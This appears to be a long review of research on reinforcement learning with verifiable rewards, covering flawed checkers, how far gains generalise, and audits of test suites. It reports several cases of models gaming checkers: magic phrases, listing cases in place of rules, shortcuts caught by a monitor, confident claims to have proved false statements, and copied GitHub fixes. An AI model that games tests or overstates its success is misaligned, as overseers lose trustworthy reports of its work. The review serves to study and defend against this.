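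To test this explanation, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Before training, they measured how common the phrase was and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than others. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with wrong answers. The first appeared in 5.9% of answers and disappeared during training, and the model ended up right 89% of the time. The second appeared in 12.8% and became dominant, and the model ended up right 2% of the time. Both checkers initially rejected most wrong answers, so Youden's index J was far above zero in both cases and did not predict the second model's failure. Phrases associated with right answers usually led to a plateau.

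Reducing false positives doesn't necessarily help either. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it had fewer false positives at the start, but the models ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this pushed the models towards consistently high or low answers. Making a fault unreliable worked better. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it. Using the exact checker for one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step.

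These faults were artificial. Plesner and colleagues also tested a more natural one by having a language model predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. With a 30B judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%. With a 4B judge, the score peaked at 70.4% and later fell to 65.2%, even as the judge's approval rose. Each result comes from a single run. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse. Plesner and colleagues' random flips lowered the score by about 2 points when only 70% of verdicts were right, so a checker's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how training on it will affect a model.

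A checker that follows exact rules can have the same weakness. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and label the eastbound ones. The task is to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checker that tests only whether the answer labels those trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains and applies the same answer again, which rejects the list because it relies on the old names but still accepts the rule.

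Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. When the labels-only checker set the reward, the scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. The labels-only score then kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. When the stricter checker set the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per checker, but the runs were otherwise identical.

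### A real test suite with real gaps

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, studies test-suite faults that nobody planted. Zhang trained a 1.5B Qwen coding model in two arms with the same 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and amount of compute. One arm based the reward on the original tests, about three per task. The other used the extra tests, about 105 per task, from an extended version of MBPP called MBPP+. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criteria before seeing the data.

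Both arms then attempted 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with extra tests of the same kind. The arm with better tests finished 0.20 points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74), well inside the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. During training, however, the arm with weak tests had collected 8.37 points more reward, which overstated its progress.

The margin is generous because training raised scores only slightly in both arms, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the others. The interval allows a true loss of 0.7 points, which would be about a third of the average gain. The model also passed both sets of tests on only about half of its training attempts, so it was less accurate than even the weak checker.

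Zhang next examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that the code was wrong in 47.57% of them. Most of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the code, such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The audit was exploratory, and its 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in certain tasks. The share was 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more failures that did not show the code was wrong. For two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%, the second after a less thorough audit.

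The weak tests therefore did reward many real bugs. Zhang argues that they selected errors the model already made, without teaching it to exploit the tests, for several reasons:

- False positives, counted as attempts that failed the extra tests, made up 14.5% of accepted attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.
- Sixteen attempts per task by the untrained model were enough to predict which tasks would produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.
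- Zhang looked at 11 tasks where a characteristic wrong output kept passing. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.
- On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. A model that had learned one trick would probably have repeated it.

Training could have amplified the checker's mistakes. In 11.9% of the groups with any accepted attempt, every accepted attempt was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. The effect probably didn't build up because each gap in the tests was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes three tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum.

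Zhang makes no claim about larger models, longer tasks or much longer training. A preregistered repeat with two other small models ran for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, though only one of the two comparisons had enough statistical power to detect a moderate rise.

### Longer tasks and stronger models

Software agents face very different conditions. They work through many steps, run commands and look up information, so they have more ways to pass the tests without doing the intended work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models describes training one of them to repair real software. The team added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and lowered the reward when it found a forbidden shortcut. The monitor therefore had information beyond the verdicts, which Moya and colleagues proved to be necessary for detecting accepted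 errors. The figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored model looks almost 8 points better when judged by the tests alone. During its training run, the pass rate stayed high, but the share of passes without shortcuts fell sharply towards the end. However, the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so a pass that used a shortcut it missed would count as a pass without one. Some flagged attempts may also have contained a correct repair.

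Task length probably accounts for much of the difference from Zhang's result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a study by Zhao and colleagues of long agent tasks, in which the gap from reward hacking grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. The type of error also differs. An agent can carry the habit of searching for an existing solution from one repair to the next, just as it can reuse a keyword that works on every sum.

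The effect of model strength is less simple. Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on their train puzzles. On the 250 hardest, OpenAI's GPT-5 took the shortcut of listing cases once, the smaller GPT-5 mini did so 59 times at its highest reasoning effort, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, did so 184 times. But GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned more, with none on the full set of 1,000 puzzles at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The most likely explanation is that a model takes a shortcut when it can find one but can't solve the puzzle properly. Greater ability makes it easier to find shortcuts and to solve puzzles properly, so it can raise or lower the rate.

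Training on verdicts doesn't always teach a model to list cases. The models without such training never did, but neither did two of the three OLMo models that had it. The third, a version of the 32B model with longer training, listed cases 13 times. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Training also can't reinforce exploiting a fault unless the model first stumbles on it. Egashira and colleagues found that one small Qwen model, already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the base models had no effect on it.

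The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, and that developers must keep improving the checker along with the model. After each stage of training, they reviewed recent attempts and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Their results support this policy for agents with many ways around a test suite, but don't establish that every fixed reward eventually fails. Helff and colleagues kept their stricter checker unchanged and no gap opened in 500 steps, although they used a 7B model and a single known loophole.

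## How generalisation was measured, and how far the gains carried

Most of the experiments in the last two sections tested models on new problems of the kind they had trained on. A good score on such a test shows that a model has learned more than the answers to its training problems, but it doesn't show how the model will do on longer problems, in another formal language, or on work that no program can judge. This table lists tests roughly in order of their distance from the training data, nearest first.

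| Test | What a good score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same collection | The model didn't just memorise its training problems | Whether it relies on quirks of the collection |
| Problems published after training | It hasn't seen these problems before | Whether they are close relatives of problems it has seen |
| Altered versions of known problems | It responds to the content of a problem as well as its wording | Whether it could solve a really different problem |
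| Longer or harder problems | Its method works beyond the sizes it practised on | Whether the method is sound or a rule of thumb that hasn't failed yet |
| Another formal language | The skill isn't tied to one checker's syntax | How much of the second language it already knew |
| Work without an automatic checker | It can do something the checker can't judge | Whether training on verdicts or some other training taught it that |

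The order is only rough, because a problem from this year's contest may be nearly identical to an old one, and a small change to an old problem can make the familiar solution useless.

### Contamination and fresh contests

A test is contaminated if its problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering them. AI companies train on much of the public internet and seldom publish the details, so outsiders usually can't rule out contamination. One likely case was the Qwen model that could complete the text of more than half the problems in MATH-500. Software benchmarks such as SWE-bench have the same weakness, since they take their problems from public projects whose fixes are also public. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and faulty tests had made SWE-bench Verified, a version screened by people, a poor measure of the best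 models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

One remedy is to test models on a contest as soon as its problems appear. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, ran models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that does this routinely. MathArena also draws new questions every month from the abstracts of recent research papers. Models answer these without web search, since they could otherwise find the paper.

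A new test soon becomes a less reliable measure of generalisation, because models may be trained on its problems once they are public. MathArena's Apex set has 12 problems from 2025 contests that no model tested in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026 the best model scored 80%. Models had certainly improved, but the problems had been public for months, so memorisation may account for some of the rise. Contests also have few problems. The USAMO has six, which is enough to track the field's progress but, as *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges, too few to rank models reliably.

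### What a generalisation bound guarantees

For new problems from the same source, ordinary statistics already give a guarantee. If a model solves 70% of 1,000 randomly chosen problems that it never trained on, its true success rate on such problems is at least 66%, with 95% confidence. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a guarantee from the training problems themselves. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

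> accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C × ln 2 / 2m)

where m is the number of training problems and C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model.

C matters because C bits can describe at most 2ᶜ different changes. The chance that a given change does well on the training problems by luck falls exponentially as m grows, so if C is small enough compared with m, it is unlikely that even one of the 2ᶜ changes will do so. Intuitively, a change that fits in a few kilobytes is too small to store the answers to half a million problems.

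With 500,000 training problems, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points allows about 14,400 bits, or less than 2 kilobytes. LoRA, a standard way of training only a small set of added parameters, needs hundreds of times more than that even in its smallest usual form, according to Kang's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The researchers therefore trained in stages:

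1. Train a teacher with ordinary RLVR, without worrying about the size of the change.
2. Train a student that has very few adjustable numbers. It writes its own solutions, and the teacher gives feedback on every token.
3. Round each of the student's numbers to one of five levels.

This is mathematically valid because the penalty depends only on the finished student, not on how the researchers found it. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% higher than the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance.

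The guarantee covers new problems from the same distribution as the training problems. For any other distribution, Zhu and colleagues need a set of labelled examples, which amounts to an ordinary test. The guarantee also bounds how often the checker will accept an answer, so an incorrect program that passes weak unit tests counts as a success. The proof assumes that the base model was fixed independently of the training problems. Many of the mathematics problems had been public since 2024, so Qwen3.5 may already have seen some of them, which would make the guarantee less secure.

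Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the model new capabilities. The bound shows that the gain wasn't memorisation of the problems used in this training. But it concerns the success rate of a typical attempt, so we can't tell from it whether the base model would have solved the same problems given many attempts.

### Altered problems

Some alterations remove a cue, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, which a model can use to work backwards to the answer. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were expressions, and scores fell by 10–20%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. With ten options, a model that can derive 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 64%, so removing the options would lower its score only to 60%.

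MathArena's BrokenArXiv test makes a more drastic change. It takes a statement from a recent paper, makes it false, and gives it to a model to prove. The model passes if it points out the error or says it can't prove the statement. The right-hand column below gives the results, and the middle column gives scores on research questions with a definite answer from the same kind of paper.

| Model | Research questions answered | False statements not "proved" |
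|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

Three of these models answered most of the research questions but usually claimed to have proved false statements. Training with an answer matcher may encourage this, because the matcher gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of failure, so a model loses nothing by bluffing. This is a guess, since the companies don't publish their training methods. GPT-5.5's score shows that the weakness isn't permanent.

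Google has started similar testing with much easier material. The benchmark it announced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* has 544 elementary prompts and measures whether a model gets a task and slight variations of it right every time, which is a much stricter standard than pass@k.

### Right numbers without the right method

Testing a model on problem lengths that were not in its training set can show whether it has learned a general method. Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, using two tasks with known methods and exactly one best solution per problem.

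In the first task, activity scheduling, the model has to choose as many activities as possible without any overlap. Suppose five activities run at these times:

- Activity 1: 06:09–07:24
- Activity 2: 07:13–08:23
- Activity 3: 07:29–09:28
- Activity 4: 08:24–10:18
- Activity 5: 04:48–06:14

The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time and takes each one that doesn't clash with those already taken. It takes activity 5, skips 1, takes 2, skips 3 and takes 4. The answer is the number 3, and the schedule is 5, 2, 4.

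Alam and Rastogi first rewarded the model only for getting the number right. After training, the most common answer from 256 attempts at each test problem had the right number 68% of the time, up from about 24% before, and the right schedule 34% of the time, up from 0.4%, so the model had learned more than the reward required. When they rewarded the exact schedule instead, the schedule was right 72% of the time.

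The model still didn't seem to use the standard method. It usually began by writing out a "sorted" list of activities, but even after training on exact schedules, only about 2% of these lists were in the right order. Sorting isn't necessary, since one can also search the list repeatedly for the next activity to finish. But the model clearly wasn't deriving its final schedule from the list it wrote first.

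When the researchers rewarded the sorting step directly, the model learned to give the whole sorted list as its final answer, overlaps included, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The model could still recover if they switched to rewarding the right number after 10 updates, but after 30 it could no longer improve even on the training problems.

The other task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list and give its length. In 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is again 3. When the reward depended only on the length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. It gave the correct length more consistently than before but rarely found the correct subsequence. Rewarding the exact subsequence raised the share of correct subsequences from about 8% to 42%.

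Alam and Rastogi conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb. After training but not before, they could predict its answers from simple features of the list, such as how often the numbers rise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the features came from patience sorting, a standard way to find the right length, so a model that solved every problem properly would also have been predictable. The missing sequences are better evidence. Rewarding the full solution repaired much of the damage in both tasks. The main results come from one 7B model.

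### Other formal languages

There is less evidence about transfer from one formal language to another. In the clearest result so far, the model trained on Dafny's verdicts also improved on simple functions in Verus. However, the two verifiers are similar, since they use the same kinds of contracts and invariants and rely on the same type of automatic prover.

Going from ordinary mathematical language to Lean is a bigger step. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 17% of the problems in ArXivLean, which requires Lean proofs of results from new papers, but answered 74% of MathArena's research questions in ordinary language. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary-language questions require a final answer, while ArXivLean requires a complete proof that may run to thousands of lines. MathArena's developers expect the Lean score to rise as models improve and Lean matures.

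### From final answers to written proofs

A proof in ordinary language is a natural test of transfer because it uses the same mathematics as contests with numerical answers, such as AIME, but an answer matcher can't grade it. Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models the 2025 USAMO, when such models were already close to the best human competitors on AIME. Each model tried all six problems four times. Four experts with Olympiad experience graded the proofs, with two grading each problem, and the maximum score was 42 points.

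The best model averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored less than 5%, including every model released before the contest. The proofs contained leaps of logic, and some extended a pattern from a few small cases to all numbers. The models almost always presented their attempts as successful, whereas human contestants generally know when they have failed. Three models used as graders also did badly, and one gave 19.5 points to a set of proofs that the experts had given 0.9.

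Some of the errors looked like by-products of training on final answers. RLVR usually requires a model to put its answer in a box so that the matcher can find it, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. When one problem asked for all the whole numbers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but then reasoned its way to a single boxed answer, 2.

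Petrov and colleagues attribute the gap between models' AIME and USAMO scores to the USAMO's demand for rigorous proof. But the USAMO problems are also harder, so some of the models would probably have missed the right answers even if no proof were required.

The gap closed within about a year. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98%, after human review of the grades. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the month after the contest, so its score may be contaminated, but a jump from under 5% to over 90% is far too large for that to matter much.

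It would be a mistake to count this as transfer from answer matching, because developers had started to reward proofs directly.

### A learned judge of proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain in detail how to do this. They note that models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and were also bad at spotting the flaws in them. Their solution was to train a language model as the checker:

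1. Collect 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, and have a model attempt them.
2. Ask experts to score a sample of the attempts as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
3. Train a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's score.
4. Train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the faults that the verifier lists are real.
5. Train a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as rewards.

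The fourth step adds the meta-verifier's ratings to the reward, because a verifier rewarded only for its score can give a bad proof a 0 and still be rewarded when it lists faults that aren't there. After this change, the average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

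The generator also had to assess its own proof. Its reward, leaving aside formatting, was

> 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and 0 if the model presents it as perfect. An answer matcher does not distinguish between the last two cases.

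As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reported faults, the proof got a low score, and if it confirmed none, the proof got a 1. These automatic labels became training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds they replaced all human labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with the experts' judgments.

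The finished system worked on hard problems by keeping a pool of proofs, checking each one 64 times and revising the best. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Experts graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's assessments. However, the contests had been public for at least several months, and the paper doesn't rule out contamination.

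This extends what a program can check, but the new checker is fallible in a way that a proof kernel isn't. Repeated checks catch a flaw that the verifier detects one time in ten, but not a flaw that it never detects, which training would reward every time.

### Mathematical objects and judges that carry over

Some problems have answers more complex than a number but simpler than a full proof, such as equations, matrices and sets. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote 248,000 graduate-level mathematics and physics problems with answers of this kind. Rule-based matchers often fail to recognise that two forms of an expression are equivalent. Human labellers judged OpenAI's o3 to be right in 94% of 168 cases where it disagreed with a common matcher. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore used a strong language model to compare answers during training.

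Four small models gained 7–18% on new problems of the same type. They also gained 7.5–17.5% on AIME 2024, where answers are numbers, and 12–25% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. So the benefit wasn't tied to the answer format. However, three of the four were base models without earlier training in answering questions, and part of their gain may come from learning to finish with a usable answer. All three formats have answer keys, so these results only show generalisation within checkable work.

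In another experiment in the same paper, Aggarwal and colleagues used checkable rewards to train a language model as a judge, then used its comparisons of responses as the reward for another model. This worked better than standard methods in mathematics, physics and instruction following, the last of which has no answer key. *VeriBound* (2026) develops a theory for a related case, in which a model learns from formal verification tools to score individual steps of reasoning and then scores steps in other tasks. Its bounds on how well this scoring transfers depend on the accuracy of the formal tool and on how much the tasks differ. Perhaps the ability to judge work transfers more easily than the ability to do it, but two lines of research are limited evidence for this.

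### Passing tests and being fit to merge

In software, an automatic checker and a human can both check the same piece of work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI.

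The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did.

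Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious, with poor code quality as the only complaint.

The trend matters more than the gap for the question of transfer. Maintainer approval rose along with test scores from 2024 to 2025, so the gains carried over to some extent. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only the best models of their time are counted. METR considers the evidence for a slower rise weak. It also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers revise their work after review, and that better prompting might fix many of the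 complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Is the gap to open-ended work growing?

Two assessments from November 2026 disagree about how far progress extends beyond checkable tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, this doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

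In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence comes from CRUX, a project that gives agents long and messy assignments. Agents built on leading models wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

Some of METR's own results point the same way. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent speed-up in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model can solve extremely hard problems but is bad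 at working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement.

The two views are compatible as they stand. If models go from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 25% on open-ended ones, they have improved at both and the gap has more than doubled. But a growing gap in percentage points could just mean that progress on open-ended tasks is delayed. If it follows the same curve a year later, the gap will widen and then close as scores on checkable tasks reach their ceiling. The disagreement is about whether the delay is getting longer, and measuring that requires scores for several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks.

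The rejected papers and useless evaluations can't settle how far the gains carried, because a verdict of "not good enough" for every attempt hides any progress below the threshold. A group of attempts that all fail gives a model no training signal in GRPO for the same reason. To measure such progress, graders would have to give partial scores, apply the same standard each year, and judge human work mixed in with the models'. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which would help.

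Records of real use also provide evidence. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. This is a serious reason not to read the chart as a forecast for ordinary work. But these records can also mislead, because people may give a model messier jobs as they come to trust it.

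METR's study of pull requests has the best design for this purpose, because it keeps the task fixed and changes only the judge. Repeating it with each new generation of models, and letting the agents respond to reviews, would show whether maintainers' approval is falling further behind test results, but not why. To find the cause, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model, one only on automatic verdicts and the other on human judgements of open-ended work, and have people grade the work of both without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy trained on automatic verdicts also improved at open-ended work, its gains would have transferred. If only the other copy improved there, progress on such work would depend on how fast people can supply judgements, or on how well learned judges can replace them.

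## How reliable the checkers are

Almost all the results so far depend on automatic checkers. Researchers have audited the main kinds and found errors in every kind, including proof kernels. Some checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work and others by accepting incorrect work. Several well-known error rates need correcting before anyone can compare them.

### Answer matchers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin tested four matchers without human graders. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A matcher that rejects one of these rewrites is certainly wrong. Xin also made changes that alter the meaning, such as raising a number by one, to see whether the matchers would accept wrong answers. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts in all.

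| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage comparison using the SymPy algebra library | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

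Most of these failures are trivial. In its LaTeX setting, the widely used matcher Math-Verify can accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The SymPy matcher accepted every equivalent answer it could parse and returned no verdict on the rest. But it was the only matcher to accept numbers that were off by one. It tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted these wrong answers when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

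Models write stray spaces and full stops less often than Xin did, so these rates don't apply directly to real answers. For those, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based matchers reject 7–14% of right answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematical answers that these matchers accept are right. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

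*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) found false positives in Math-Verify too: it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on how strictly one reads the instructions.

Rejecting right answers is less dangerous in training than accepting wrong ones, because models can learn to avoid a format that the matcher rejects, as Egashira and colleagues found. It is a bigger problem when comparing published scores. Math-Verify's two settings gave different verdicts on half of Xin's rewrites, and papers rarely state which setting they used.

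### Tests that accept wrong programs

The tests that the EvalPlus project added to HumanEval in 2023 to create HumanEval+ lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19–29%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* notes that users have also reported wrong tests and wrong reference solutions in MBPP+, another EvalPlus benchmark.

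SWE-bench has a similar weakness. It asks a model to fix a reported problem in a real project, then runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests confirm one particular solution, and nobody designed them to catch every wrong one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, in two stages:

1. A language model writes tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never run.
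2. A language model writes plausible but wrong fixes that pass all the tests so far, then writes new tests that reject them.

The procedure strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, an agent had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

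The 19.8% could be too high or too low, because some wrong patches may pass even the new tests, and some of the new tests may require details that a correct solution doesn't need. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found overly strict tests in 53 of them, and corrected these before computing their results.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared how each patch and the developers' fix behaved on further inputs. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. The same happened on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks.

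The comparison lowered the rate for SWE-bench Verified from 28.6% to 22.4%, because on three tasks the model's supposedly wrong patches were the developers' fix or equivalent to it. The higher figure is about the same as the 28.5% that other papers cite from Rajan's earlier work. Even 22.4% may be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. Only four tasks showed a difference in a case that the problem description covers.

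The rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the attacker, even though the tests had not changed. The same tests therefore become less reliable as models get better at finding their gaps.

Checkers accept fewer errors from models that are trying to solve the problem rather than exploit the tests. Rajan also examined 873 repairs from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across three model reviews. No person checked these judgements. One of the wrong repairs removed security checks from a sign-in service. The error rate among these repairs is more relevant to ordinary training, at least until a model learns to look for gaps in the tests.

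### Tests that reject right programs

Tests for real software also reject a lot of correct work. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas*. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening. OpenAI later chose 138 of the 500 that its models solved inconsistently and had at least six engineers review each one. According to Rajan's summary, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 had no such fault.

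*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, by Claude and GPT models. To report that a task's tests rejected a valid fix, a model had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. The models did this for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and Claude and GPT models agreed on 963 of these. Running the tests proves that they rejected the alternative fix, but the models still had to judge whether that fix was valid.

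The largest repair so far concerns SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks:

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading software or its environment | 228 | 19 |
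| Tests miss part of the task or check irrelevant details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Of the 480 tasks, 403 had unstated requirements, contradictions or grading faults, all of which can make correct solutions fail. The number of tasks where a correct solution did fail may be lower, because many of the grading repairs only narrowed the set of tests that run, to prevent crashes and timeouts. In a typical case of an unstated requirement, the instructions led two agents to report the name `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.

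Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. When they revised a task's instructions, a second engineer tried to solve the task from the new text alone, and the revision counted only if that solution passed. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, so the repair did little to reduce false positives. When Rajan attacked 100 of the repaired tasks, 23 still accepted a patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix.

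A correct test result can also overstate a model's ability if the model copied the patch. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access, one model copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

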